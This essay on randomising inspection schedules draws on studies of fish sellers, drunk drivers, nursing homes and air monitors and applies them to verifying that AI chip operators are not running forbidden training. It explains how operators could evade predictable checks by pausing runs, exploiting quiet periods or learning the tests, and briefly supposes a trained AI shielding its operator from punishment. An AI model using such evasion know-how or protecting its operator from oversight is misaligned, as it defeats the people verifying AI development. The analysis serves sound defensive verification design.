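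Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak built a model in which the first and third effects work against each other. A seller starts out expecting an inspection on 5% of days and updates that estimate depending on whether inspectors visit. Hiding hake barely works at first, but it works better with each visit the seller sees, until it prevents 70% of fines. The table below uses numbers from their simulations to show the daily chance of a fine that a seller who hides hake would expect, with inspections on either 50% or 30% of days.

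| Days so far | Visits seen, frequent schedule | Expected chance of a fine | Visits seen, infrequent schedule | Expected chance of a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 12.8% | 3 | 10.0% |
| 20 | 10 | 6.0% | 6 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 11.1% | 30 | 6.9% |

In this model, frequent visits deter more than infrequent ones after ten days, because sellers on both schedules are still bad at hiding. By day 20, sellers on the frequent schedule expect more inspections but can avoid 70% of fines, compared with 35% for those on the infrequent schedule, so frequent visits deter less. By day 100, sellers on both schedules know all the tricks, and frequent visits deter more again because they make an inspection more likely. Frequent visits deter less only while the sellers who face them have learned more about avoiding fines than sellers on the infrequent schedule.

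The shoppers' reports are consistent with sellers learning. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits either hid it or claimed it was frozen. After a fourth visit, almost all did. But these percentages exaggerate the learning, because they also rise when sellers who displayed their hake openly stop selling it. Across all stalls in inspected circuits, 3.2% hid hake and 7.2% sold it as frozen. Neither happened in uninspected circuits more than 10 kilometers from an inspected one.

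An earlier version of the study, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, found that hiding hake was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable inspections as in the other groups (p = 0.01). The 2022 version leaves this comparison out. The result is suggestive, but so few sellers hid hake that the ratio is probably based on about 20 sightings, and I wouldn't design an inspection system around it.

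### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

*The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011, which compared fixed checkpoints for drunk drivers with randomly rotated ones. Some stations always held their evening checkpoints on the road where they expected to catch the most drunk drivers. Others rotated them on random days among the three roads where they expected to catch the most. These stations held one, two or three checkpoints a week for one to three months, while a control group held almost none.

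Night-time accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36% around stations that rotated their checkpoints, although the fall in deaths was only marginally significant. The effects of fixed checkpoints were much smaller and could have been due to chance. The improvement from rotating checkpoints lasted at least 90 days after they ended.

At fixed checkpoints, the police caught fewer drunk drivers per night when they held checks more often. Accidents didn't fall significantly, so many drivers had probably switched to other roads. Police who looked only at their own records might have concluded that drunk driving was declining. At rotating checkpoints, more frequent checks didn't reduce the number caught per night. A chip verifier that finds fewer violations over time should likewise consider whether operators have learned to avoid its checks.

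However, drivers didn't simply move to the next-best road. After the campaign, the police held one checkpoint at each station's second-best location. Where checkpoints had rotated, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers than in the control group. Where all the earlier checks had been on another road, they still caught 32% fewer. Banerjee and colleagues think drivers who saw a checkpoint on the main road expected others on the second road, but were more willing to try the third.

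The Indian results support making checks unpredictable, but not the idea that frequent checks backfire. Accidents fell more where checkpoints were more frequent, though the estimates are too noisy to say by how much. The results may differ from Chile's because drivers could learn where the police would be but had no easy way to fool a breathalyzer, while fish sellers could learn both when inspectors came and how to get past them.

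### Dates that past checks don't reveal

Chip operators could spot a fixed schedule quickly. If inspectors pick days at random, the chance that four weekly checks all fall on the same weekday is 1 in 343, so an operator that sees this can be fairly sure there's a pattern. If checks are daily and always come at the same hour, four days are enough to reach a similar conclusion.

A verifier can prevent this by having a computer make a secret random draw each hour to decide whether to check. A 1-in-456 chance each hour gives an average gap of 19 days. Cheaters could then estimate the average rate from past checks, but they couldn't predict the date of the next one. In Chile, unpredictable visits cost about 10% more because inspectors had to be on call, but remote checks of chips would mostly avoid this expense.

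Even if the dates are random, a fixed number of checks can reveal when no more are coming. The Chilean researchers varied the day of the visit but kept the weekly total constant. A seller on the once-a-week schedule who saw an inspector on Monday could have sold hake safely for the rest of the week. The sellers had only a month to notice this, but a chip operator would have years. If a verifier made exactly one snapshot check on a random day each week, an average of three safe days would follow it. An operator could train only on those days, as with a minimum gap between checks, and finish a 60-day run in about 20 weeks. The verifier should therefore let the number of checks vary, even if some weeks have several and others have none.

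### Changing what the checks look for

Even when inspection dates are secret, an operator can learn what the checks examine. It can follow the rules for a year while studying every request the verifier makes, and start a forbidden run only when it knows how to hide one.

This could make frequent checks reduce the chance of detection if operators learn fast enough. With checks every 19 days on average and a sensitivity of 0.5, a 60-day run has an 80% chance of detection. If the verifier doubles the rate, but the extra practice helps the operator reduce the sensitivity to 0.2, the chance falls to 72%. Doubling the rate lowers the chance of detection whenever it cuts the sensitivity by more than half.

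Making fewer checks is a poor solution, though. A chip agreement would last for years, so operators would eventually learn the weaknesses of an unchanging check even if it were rare. The fish sellers could learn only when an inspector came, but chip operators may not need to wait for the verifier. NVIDIA's customers can already request attestations of their own chips on demand, so an operator could practice against the same kind of check as often as it liked.

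Varying the content of the checks is more promising. Suppose a verifier has five kinds of test and an operator has learned to beat four of them. If every check uses one of those four, the operator is safe. If each check instead uses a test drawn at random from all five, and the fifth always works, the sensitivity is 0.2 and the chance of detecting the 60-day run is 47%. An operator whose further loss would be four times its gain can be deterred by a chance of only 20%. Using all five tests every time would catch the run now, but it would also give the operator more chances to study the fifth.

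It would be even better if the operator couldn't tell which test the verifier used. The verifier could request the same logs each time but analyze a different, secretly chosen part of them. Cankaya's proposal to recheck old records with newer software has a similar advantage.

The verifier also has to be careful about which excuses it accepts. Chilean inspectors saw the "frozen" hake but were less likely to fine the seller, even though the ban covered frozen hake too. Many sellers admitted to the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. If a chip verifier routinely accepts that a mismatched hash came from a software update, operators will learn to schedule an update whenever they need an excuse. The verifier could instead closely investigate a random share of these cases, however ordinary the explanation sounds.

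Operators may also learn from one another. In Chile, 4% of sellers in uninspected circuits within 10 kilometers of an inspected one hid their hake or claimed it was frozen. In Rajasthan, the researchers found no sign that news of a checkpoint spread quickly among drivers. A method for beating a chip check could spread much further, because it may be software that one operator can copy or sell to another. When the verifier discovers such a method at one site, it should change the test everywhere and recheck its existing records.

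Varying the tests helps only if they have different weaknesses. An operator that has extracted a chip's private key can forge its signed location, firmware measurements and logs, so choosing among those three at random wouldn't help catch it. At least some tests have to not depend on the key, such as power measurements from a meter the operator doesn't control or a physical inspection of the chip.

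## Predictable inspections of American nursing homes

Inspections can be predictable even when their dates are secret. American nursing homes don't know which day inspectors will come, but federal law requires inspections about once a year on average and at least once every 15 months, so a home that has just been inspected probably won't be inspected again for a while. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) found that homes provide worse care during this period and more of their patients die. They estimate that completely random timing would save about as many lives as 10% more inspections.

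### Care between inspections

Inspectors spend about five days at a home and can cite it for more than 200 kinds of violation. The government publishes the results, and a home that doesn't fix its violations can lose its public funding. About 74% of inspections come 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. For a home that hasn't been inspected again yet, the chance of an inspection in a given week is close to zero for about 35 weeks and then climbs steeply to roughly 10%. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last inspection also helps predict the next one for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and drug factories.

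Researchers can rarely see how firms behave when no inspector is there, but nursing homes must report their staffing for every day. Gandhi and colleagues built a single index of effort from payroll records for 2017 to 2019 and data on how often homes restrained patients or gave them antipsychotic drugs. They took data on deaths between 2013 and 2019 from the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that covers nearly all nursing home patients.

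Effort jumps when inspectors arrive. It stays somewhat high for up to 20 weeks, while inspectors may return to check whether the home has fixed its violations, and then falls to its lowest level. It rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Apart from the inspection itself, the changes are small, with staff hours per resident varying by about 1%. But survival follows the same pattern. About 4.1% of patients die in any four-week period, and a one-standard-deviation increase in effort goes with 5.4% fewer deaths. Effort late in the cycle is about 0.15 standard deviations above its low point, which implies about 0.8% fewer deaths.

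Healthier patients don't seem to explain this, because the survival rate that Gandhi and colleagues predicted from patients' age, diagnoses and other characteristics barely changed over the cycle. Tip-offs don't explain it either, because staffing rose on the first day of an inspection but not in the days before, and homes did worse when inspectors came earlier than usual. Homes apparently respond to the risk of an inspection without knowing its date.

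### Simulating other schedules

Gandhi and colleagues couldn't observe homes under a truly random schedule, so they built a model of how a home chooses its effort each week. More effort costs more, and changing it quickly is especially expensive because hiring and training take time. The benefit is a better result if inspectors come. That result depends on a running total of effort:

total this week = 0.75 × effort this week + 0.25 × total last week

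Less than 1% of a home's effort still counts after four weeks, so a home gains little by working hard long before an inspection. Gandhi and colleagues chose the costs that made the model reproduce the real pattern of effort, then changed the hazard rate and recalculated what homes would do. The table shows how many lives the threat of inspection saves each year in the model, compared with no inspections.

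| Timing | 25% fewer inspections | Current number | 25% more inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly predictable | 576 | 771 | 973 |
| As now | 661 | 886 | 1,112 |
| Unpredictable | 735 | 978 | 1,225 |

At the current number of inspections, unpredictable timing would save 92 more lives a year than the present schedule, an increase of 10%. Perfectly predictable timing would save 12.9% fewer lives than the present schedule. Unpredictable timing would save 27% more lives than perfectly predictable timing.

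The 10% estimate is more reliable than the estimate of 886 lives. The study's confidence interval for the number of lives is 841 to 930, but this seems to omit uncertainty about how much effort reduces deaths, which could change the figure by more than a quarter in either direction. That uncertainty affects every schedule equally, so it cancels out of the percentage. The percentage still depends on the model, and it was 12% in an earlier version of the study (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025).

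The model also assumes that homes understand their inspection schedule. Uruguayan firms barely reacted to the audit odds in their letters, but nursing homes might learn about random timing quickly from experience. If each week had an equal chance of an inspection, about half of the homes would get their next one within 35 weeks, a period in which inspections used to be very unlikely.

Gandhi and colleagues also conclude that increasing the number of inspections is 50% more effective when timing is unpredictable, but this figure includes the benefit of changing the timing. Adding 25% more inspections saves 226 lives under the present timing, while adding them and making the timing unpredictable saves 339, which is 50% more. Changing the timing alone saves 92 of those 339 lives, so the extra inspections save the other 247, only 9% more than under the present timing. In a variant of the model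 without return visits, the same calculation gives 29%. Unpredictability makes extra inspections more valuable in both versions, but it's unclear by how much.

### Why steady risk can work better

Random timing helps with nursing homes because their response to the risk of inspection is concave, meaning that each increase in risk adds less effort than the one before. The first improvements are cheap, but a home that is already working hard has to pay for overtime or hire more staff.

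Suppose a regulator inspects each home every 50 weeks on average. It could give each home a steady 2% chance of an inspection every week. Or it could leave a home alone for 40 weeks after an inspection and then give it a 10% chance each week until the next one, which would come after another ten weeks on average. Under this peaked schedule, a home spends 80% of its time at no risk of inspection and 20% at a weekly risk of 10%.

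If a 10% risk makes a home add ten units of effort, the better schedule depends on what it does at 2%:

| Response to risk | Effort at 2% risk | Effort at 10% risk | Average effort, steady schedule | Average effort, peaked schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 3 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Proportional | 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Convex | 1 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The peaked schedule works better in the last row because a low risk of inspection has little effect and a high risk has a large one. This could happen if improving care had a large fixed cost, such as opening a new ward, that was worth paying only when an inspection was likely. In the extreme case, a home ignores any risk below, say, 5%. A steady 2% risk then has no effect, while the peaked schedule makes the home behave for a fifth of the time.

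The decision to start a forbidden training run is closer to this extreme case, because an operator either starts the run or doesn't. But a verifier that can't deter cheating all year would gain less than a nursing home inspector from concentrating its checks in a few weeks, because patients benefit from every week of better care, while an operator needs only one period without checks. Forty weeks without checks, for example, would leave enough time for four 60-day runs in a row.

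The raw data on nursing homes may also overstate how well a steady low risk works. When the risk reaches 2% under the present schedule, some of a home's effort is preparation for the much higher risk it knows will soon follow. The model accounts for this by penalizing rapid changes, which is one reason to trust its 10% figure more than one read directly off the curve.

### The cost in information

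The regulator and the public also learn from inspections which homes are good, but that information goes out of date. In the model, information about the changeable part of a home's quality loses half its value in about six weeks. Under random timing, some homes would go much longer without an inspection, so the regulator would know less about them. If the average gap between inspections were 53 weeks, about 29% of gaps would exceed the legal limit of 15 months and about 14% would exceed two years.

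Gandhi and colleagues measure information as the share of the variation in quality that the regulator can account for. Random timing reduces this share from 56.3% to 54.8% in an average week, while perfectly predictable timing leaves it almost unchanged. Of the 56.3%, 46.7 percentage points come from lasting differences between homes, which the regulator would eventually learn under any schedule. The latest inspection adds only the other 9.6 points, and random timing removes 1.5 of them, or about 16%.

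Even so, the regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current schedule. Economic theory has no general answer on whether predictable or random timing is better, but random timing seems worth the lost information here.

Long gaps between chip checks matter most when a violation is lasting or when old records disappear. With random checks every 19 days on average, about 4% of gaps would be longer than 60 days. A chip smuggled abroad at the start of such a gap could go unnoticed until the next check, and a log that kept only 60 days of records would lose some evidence before the verifier could read it.

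### Air monitors that ran one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used a far more predictable schedule. It uses air monitors to decide whether each county meets the legal limits on particulate matter (soot and other small particles). Factories in a county that fails face stricter rules, and the local government can lose federal highway grants. To save money, many monitors ran only one day in six, and the EPA published the dates before the start of each year. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to see what happened on the other five days.

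The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much particles in the air block sunlight, in squares 10 kilometers wide. Zou found that pollution in the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days from 2001 to 2013. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared where monitors that ran every sixth day closed.

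The average is small partly because most places had little reason to cheat most of the time. The gap was more than 7% in counties whose pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and almost zero where the air had recently been clean. Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since they were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy.

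Large gaps were also more common in areas with many wood product factories. These factories use only about 60% of their capacity, so they may be able to move production from one day to another. Coal power plants often run around the clock, and changing their output for one day would be expensive.

Around monitors that ran one day in three, the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. Zou suggests that doubling the frequency of monitoring could therefore prevent much of the cheating. The EPA didn't choose these sites at random, but it often monitored more frequently where pollution was worse and cheating should have been more tempting. Polluters may have found it too costly to cut emissions every third day.

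Zou also considered random dates but saw practical problems. Staff have to visit many of the monitors to collect filters, and if the EPA sent local governments a random calendar in advance, they might share it with polluters. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) still described predictable schedules of one day in three, six or 12. EPA's *Sampling Schedule Calendar* lists dates only up to 2024, and anyone who wants later ones has to ask a regional office. This offers little protection if the cycle continues, because anyone who knows one date can count forward to the next.

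### How quickly a violation can stop

A 10% improvement from random timing seems modest next to the results from Chile, where unpredictable visits reduced illegal hake sales about three times as much as predictable ones. This is partly because nursing home inspections are already somewhat unpredictable, which leaves less to gain. Nursing homes also can't prepare for an inspection as quickly as fish sellers, who can hide their hake in minutes, because recruiting and training a good team takes time.

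Homes can make some changes quickly. They call in extra staff when inspectors arrive, and Chen and Dillender's *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that they also admit fewer patients and temporarily discharge more in response to an inspection. But lasting improvements take longer. In Gandhi and colleagues' model, a home that knows the exact week of its inspection starts improving beforehand to avoid a sudden, expensive change. This probably helps explain why perfectly predictable inspections would still save 87% as many lives as the present ones.

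Food businesses can clean up faster. *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* (2021) reports that businesses received 21% more demerits and 31% more citations for critical violations when inspectors visited them first, by surprise, than when inspectors reached them later.

A training run can stop even faster. Suppose each pause for a check loses the operator an hour of training, and the verifier makes a snapshot check at noon every day. A 60-day run then takes about 62.5 days, and none of the checks finds it. With two predictable checks a day, the run takes about 65 days and still goes undetected. Random checks averaging one a year would do better than either schedule, because with a sensitivity of 0.5 they would catch the run about 8% of the time.

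So the nursing home result that random timing is worth 10% more inspections doesn't apply to violations like this. Predictable snapshot checks would have to be so frequent that pausing for them left almost no time to train. Random timing matters much less for violations that leave reliable records or take weeks to undo.

Nursing homes add staff during an inspection because it lasts for days. Similarly, if a chip verifier asks for a report on what a chip is doing and gives the operator until the next day to reply, the operator can stop a prohibited run before replying. The report should therefore describe what the chip was doing at the moment of the request, and the verifier should reject or investigate late replies.

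A verifier could find out whether operators can predict its checks by copying Zou's method and adding a second, continuous measurement. A power meter outside the operator's control would be enough, even if it couldn't distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. If power use regularly changed shortly before a check, the operator would probably have found a pattern in the schedule or learned the dates from a leak.

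## When random timing beats a fixed schedule

Random inspection dates made a large difference to Chilean fish sellers and a modest one to American nursing homes. In economists' models, a fixed schedule is cheaper under some assumptions. Which schedule is better depends largely on whether a check reveals only what someone is doing now or also what they did earlier. In most of the models, economists look for the cheapest schedule that keeps everyone honest. A verifier that expects some operators to cheat anyway also has to consider how quickly each schedule would catch them.

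### Checks that see only the present

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to analyze whether teachers should announce what a test will cover. Drivers pay a fine only if the police are watching while they speed, so police monitoring is a snapshot check. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) explains that the cheapest way to prevent speeding is to spread the monitoring evenly at random over all the places or times where drivers should slow down.

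Suppose speeding for one mile is worth $5 to a driver and the fine is $100. A 5% chance of meeting the police on each mile is then enough to deter speeding, and five police cars hidden at random along 100 miles of road create that chance. If the police favored one half of the road, drivers would speed on the other half.

With only three cars, the chance per mile is 3%, and hiding them along the whole road deters nobody. The police would do better to announce that all three are somewhere on a particular 60-mile stretch, where the chance is again 5%. Lazear similarly argues that teachers should tell students who find learning hard exactly what the test requires, because these students need concentrated incentives.

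For snapshot checks of chips, the days of the year correspond to the miles of road. An operator that can pause its training run will train on the days when checks are least likely. In the earlier example, with checks every 19 days on average, a 60-day run faced an 80% risk of being caught. Suppose the verifier raised the rate of checks by half in alternate weeks and halved it in the others. The average number of checks would stay the same, but an operator that noticed the pattern could train only in the quieter weeks and cut its risk to 55%. Announcing a protected stretch would not help here, because the operator could do its whole run in the unprotected part of the year.

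### Motivating a firm and learning about it

Some misconduct has effects that are still visible at a later check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a firm whose product is either good or bad. Shocks arrive at a rate λ, and after each one the product is more likely to be good if the firm is making an effort. An inspection shows the public the product's current quality. The firm faces no fines, but it earns more when people think its product is good.

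Effort today pays off only if its effect survives until the next inspection, and the firm also discounts future income at a rate r. Varas and colleagues show that the firm makes a full effort if, at every moment,

average of exp(−(r + λ)τ) ≥ q

where τ is the time until the next inspection and q is a threshold that rises with the cost of effort.

Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and q is 0.5. On a fixed schedule, the firm's incentive is weakest just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. To keep the firm motivated even then, the regulator must inspect every 8.3 months, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of each cycle. If inspections instead arrive at random at a constant rate m, the average in the formula is m/(m + r + λ) at all times, and one inspection a year on average is enough. Random timing therefore saves 31% of the inspections. For any values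 of r, λ and q that the model allows, a constant rate is the cheapest way to provide incentives, as long as the regulator isn't much more impatient than the firm.

Periodic inspections are better if the regulator mainly wants information, for example to steer children toward good schools. The regulator would learn almost nothing by inspecting the same school again just after an inspection. Random timing wastes some inspections this way and leaves other schools unexamined for too long.

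A regulator that wants both incentives and information should combine the two schedules. After each inspection, it leaves the firm alone for a fixed quiet period, may inspect it exactly when that period ends, and otherwise inspects it at a constant hazard rate from then on. With the numbers above and a four-month quiet period, the regulator would inspect 40% of firms when the four months end and the others at random, after another year on average. The average gap between inspections is then 11.3 months, close to the 12 months of fully random timing. The best length for the quiet period depends on how much the regulator values information.

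Varas and colleagues find that fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, and random dates work better when inspections are expensive or effort is expensive for the firm. They also expect moderate fines to favor fixed dates, because firms would then need less pressure from inspections. But if quality changes very quickly, the quiet period disappears and random inspections at a constant hazard rate are best from the start. With chips, the speed of change depends on what is being checked. A smuggled chip is likely to still be abroad at the next check, and the verifier wants to know where it is whether or not checks deter smuggling, so there's a case for some regularity in location checks. What a chip is computing can change within seconds, which favors random checks.

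### Why the agent's task matters

Ball and Knoepfle study inspections that reveal past conduct. In their model, an agent runs a long project and gets paid while it lasts. Honest work can end the project with a success, such as a discovery, and shirking can end it with a disaster, such as a bank failure. If an inspection shows that the agent has shirked, the inspector ends the project immediately.

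When inspections are perfect, fixed dates are best if honest work mainly brings successes, and random inspections with a constant hazard rate are best if honest work mainly prevents disasters. An inspection planned for next year matters only if the project lasts that long, so an agent who expects the project to end soon will care little about it, even if he is patient by nature. Ball and Knoepfle's results depend on this effective impatience, which changes with what the agent plans to do.

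Suppose a bank never fails if it is careful but has a 50% chance of failing each year if it is reckless. An inspection due in exactly one year would reach a reckless bank in time only half of the time. If the inspector instead tosses a coin and comes either almost immediately or in two years, the average wait is still one year, so a careful bank gets as many inspections as before. But the inspector now has a 62.5% chance of reaching a reckless bank before it fails (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25), because coming early raises the chance by 50 percentage points while coming late lowers it by only 25.

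With the coin toss, a bank that gets no early visit knows it is safe for two years. A constant hazard rate keeps the benefit of spreading out the dates without creating a safe period.

Fixed dates are better for the funder when a researcher has a 50% chance of finishing each year if he works, but never finishes if he idles and keeps collecting his salary. If he works, the funder pays for an inspection due in one year only half of the time, because otherwise he has already finished. With the coin toss, the funder pays 62.5% of the time. An idle researcher will still be there whenever the inspector comes, so spreading the dates around the same average barely does more to deter him.

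The choice of schedule can greatly affect the cost of inspections. Suppose that, without inspections, shirking would be worth twice as much to the agent as working. Ignoring ordinary interest, random inspections cost 50% more than fixed ones if working ends the project twice as fast as shirking, and 17% less if shirking ends it twice as fast as working. If the agent's conduct doesn't affect how long the project lasts, perfect inspections cost the same on either schedule.

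A forbidden training run is more like the reckless bank than the idle researcher. Once the run is finished, a scheduled check may no longer worry an operator that expects the AI it trained to protect it from punishment. A whistleblower might also expose the run before the check. In both cases, cheating shortens how long the check can threaten the operator, so random timing works better in the inspection model even when checks reveal past cheating.

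### Incomplete and fading evidence

Ball and Knoepfle then allow for shirking that leaves no trace. While the agent shirks, evidence appears at a rate δ, so after shirking for a time D he still passes an inspection with probability exp(−δD). Once evidence exists, every later inspection finds it. If an inspection finds none, repeating it the next day is nearly useless. The detection formula used so far instead gives each check a separate chance of catching the same violation.

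Imperfect inspections should therefore be further apart. Fixed dates remain best for agents who mainly pursue successes, and if inspections are imprecise enough, they also become best for agents who mainly prevent disasters. With more precise inspections, the best schedule for preventing disasters has the same form as the combined schedule in Varas and colleagues' model, although here the inspector doesn't value information for its own sake. Each inspection is followed by a period with no inspections, and another inspection may take place when that period ends. If it doesn't, the next inspection comes at a random time, with a constant hazard rate.

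In one of Ball and Knoepfle's examples, if the unit of time is a year, shirking leaves evidence after 73 days on average. Their formulas then give a quiet period of 131 days, with a 68% chance of an inspection on the last day. If there is no inspection that day, the inspector waits another 165 days on average before inspecting.

With snapshot checks, an operator could exploit a quiet period just as it could exploit the minimum gap described earlier. A quiet period is safe in this model only because evidence from it is still there at the next inspection.

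That may not be true of chips. A log can expire, or an operator can return to permitted work and clean up. Ball and Knoepfle cover this case by letting evidence fade once the agent starts working honestly again, and they compare the resulting behavior to cramming for an exam. If evidence fades quickly enough, the quiet period disappears and a constant hazard rate is the only best policy. In the example above, this happens if evidence lasts two months or less on average. Shorter-lived evidence also requires more frequent inspections:

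| Average life of evidence after cheating stops | Average gap between random inspections |
|---|---|
| 61 days | 165 days |
| 14 days | 43 days |
| 7 days | 22 days |
| 1 day | 3 days |

The exact gaps depend on the example's payoffs, but the pattern should also hold for chips. The sooner evidence disappears, the more a record check works like a snapshot check.

### Catching a 60-day run

An operator that knows the dates of snapshot checks can pause its run for each one and never be caught. Random checks at the same average rate catch it with the probability derived earlier.

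Even when dates are random, the first check can give warning of the rest if checks come in batches, as with the food inspections described earlier. Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, found a similar pattern in shared buildings in Los Angeles, where inspectors recorded 16% more of the most serious violations when they visited only one business there that day. An operator with five data centers would get the same warning if the verifier always checked them one after another, so the verifier must either draw each site's date independently or check all the sites at once.

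If record checks are perfect, both schedules catch the run, but random checks take longer on average. When checks come at a fixed interval T and the violation starts at a random moment, the verifier finds it after T/2 on average and T at most. If a check is instead equally likely at every moment (a constant hazard rate), with the same average gap T, the verifier finds the violation after T on average, with no upper limit.

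A fixed schedule's advantage in average delay disappears if the operator knows the dates, because it can start a violation right after a check and go undetected for the full interval T. But the delay still can't exceed T. Monthly checks on fixed dates are certain to find the violation within about 30 days. Random checks would have to come every ten days on average, three times as often, to have a 95% chance of finding it in that time.

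If the verifier wants to stop the run before it finishes, the better schedule depends on whether the interval between checks is shorter than the run. The table gives the chance that a perfect record check comes during a 60-day run. When check dates are fixed, the operator starts the run right after a check.

| Average gap between checks | Known fixed dates | Random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100% | 86% |
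| 50 days | 100% | 70% |
| 90 days | 0% | 49% |
| 180 days | 0% | 28% |

Fixed dates are better in the first two rows and useless in the last two. An operator with enough chips can also choose how long its run takes. If it doubled its chips and finished in 30 days, checks on fixed dates every 50 days would no longer stop it in time, while random checks would still have a 45% chance of stopping it. A verifier unsure how short a run could be should therefore be wary of relying on fixed dates alone.

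### A verifier that might skip checks

These models make the strong assumption that the inspector announces a policy and keeps to it. If the policy works, the inspector will keep finding nothing and may be tempted to save money by skipping inspections. Achim and Knoepfle (2024), in *Relational enforcement*, consider an inspector who can't commit to a policy in advance. They find that random timing gives such an inspector no advantage over inspecting on predictable dates.

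In the model, a fixed schedule keeps the inspector honest because everyone can see when an inspection is missed. The agent being inspected would conclude that the inspector had stopped paying attention, and would stop complying. To avoid this, the inspector carries out the inspections as scheduled. When inspections are random, a skipped one is hard to notice because the gap could be due to chance. If random checks came every 134 days on average, an operator would have to go 13 months without one before the chance of so long a gap fell to 5%.

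Random inspections would be cheaper than predictable ones if the inspector could commit itself. Their advantage is greatest when compliance can change quickly, because predictable inspections must then be so frequent that their cost grows without limit. Agents in this model also report their own lapses in return for lower fines, so the inspector learns nothing new from an inspection, and periodic reviews can't be justified as a source of information.

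In a model without fines or other payments, Ahmadzadeh (2026, *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*) also finds that an inspector with limited commitment prefers deterministic inspections. In a model by Achim and Knoepfle (2025), random inspections can still occur without commitment when the inspector's trust is high, but the agent then makes only a partial effort.

Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to make a promise of random checks credible. The first is to have one body plan the inspections and another carry them out. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the national regulator schedules audits and the Bundesbank performs them, so the body that decides on an audit doesn't bear its cost. The second is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the results. The EPA's public database listed more than 44,000 facilities inspected in the year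 to April 2021.

A chip verifier with 50 operators could publish how many checks it makes each month. If it checked each operator every 19 days on average, the monthly total would average 79 and usually fall between about 61 and 97, so people would soon notice if it quietly halved its checks. But, as in Chile, it shouldn't fix the total in advance. It could also derive its dates from a secret number, publish a hash of that number in advance and reveal the number at the end of the year. Anyone could then confirm that it had made every check, but if the number leaked early, it would reveal all the remaining dates.

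A verifier may also keep checking because it wants to learn whether the risk has changed. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models an inspector facing a risk that comes and goes, such as a new security flaw. The inspector learns about the risk only by monitoring. If it uses past detections only to decide whether a check is worthwhile today, it does no better in the long run than an inspector that ignores the data, because it stops checking when the risk seems low and doesn't notice when the risk returns. An inspector that also values what it will learn keeps monitoring, and agents cheat less because they expect this.

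This benefit disappears if the agents see the same detection data as the inspector. A chip verifier might therefore publish how many checks it makes but delay publishing the results.

### Using logs instead of surprise

Checking records on fixed dates largely avoids the commitment problem, because a missed check is obvious. The dates also do not need to be secret, as long as the log covers the whole time since the last check.

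Suppose the verifier reads the logs every 120 days, but each log keeps only the last 30 days of records. An operator can train for 60 days right after a check, and its log will contain only permitted work by the next one. If the verifier instead reads the same logs at random, every 120 days on average, it has 90 days to find the run and catches it 53% of the time. Keeping the logs for 120 days would raise that to 78%. With fixed dates, it would raise detection from zero to 100%. Keeping logs longer can therefore replace some of the randomness, and storing records for another 90 days may be much cheaper than making more checks.

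The log must also be complete and impossible for the operator to alter, or fixed dates will again give the operator time to prepare. A verifier with 120 days of logs could read them every 90 days on published dates, which would deter a 60-day run but might not stop it before it finished. The verifier could then use its random checks to compare what the chips are doing with what the logs record at that moment. Those checks must stay unpredictable, because an operator that knew their dates could keep an accurate log only on those days.

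## Attestation schedules for small connected devices

Engineers have already studied when to attest sensors, smart meters and other small networked devices. Many of these devices are too weak to run antivirus software, so a server instead requests a hash of the device's program memory, protected by a secret key, and compares it with the correct value. This checks the memory only at the time of the request, so it misses malware that infects a device and removes itself before the next request.

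### Measuring often and collecting rarely

*ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) proposed that the device measure itself on a schedule and store the results until the verifier collects them. Each result contains the time, a hash of the device's memory and a code computed from both with the secret key. Only the protected measurement program can read the key, and no software can change the clock. The results can be stored in ordinary memory because malware could delete or alter them but couldn't forge replacements, so the verifier would notice.

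The scheme sets the time between measurements, T_M, and the time between collections, T_C. A shorter T_M gives malware less time to enter and leave undetected, while a shorter T_C lets the verifier learn sooner what the device has recorded. If a device measures itself every hour and the verifier collects the results once a day, malware that stays on the device will show up in a measurement after half an hour on average, and the verifier will find out about 12 hours later.

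The tasks scheduled at the two intervals also take different amounts of time. On a 1 GHz test board, measuring 10 MB of memory took 285.6 milliseconds, while sending the stored results took 0.015 milliseconds. Shavit's scheme for AI chips separates logging from inspection in the same way.

A device with room for n results overwrites the oldest one when it runs out of space, so the time between collections (T_C) can be at most n times the time between measurements (T_M). Hourly measurements and daily collections therefore need 24 slots. The newest result may be up to T_M old, so the verifier can also request a fresh measurement during collection, for example just after a software update.

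### Irregular times from a secret

If the schedule is predictable, malware can leave the device before each measurement. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest irregular intervals. After each measurement, a random-number generator sets the next interval, between a lower and an upper limit. The generator is seeded with a secret key that the device shares with the verifier. Malware can't read the key or the timer, but the verifier can use the key to work out when the measurements should have happened.

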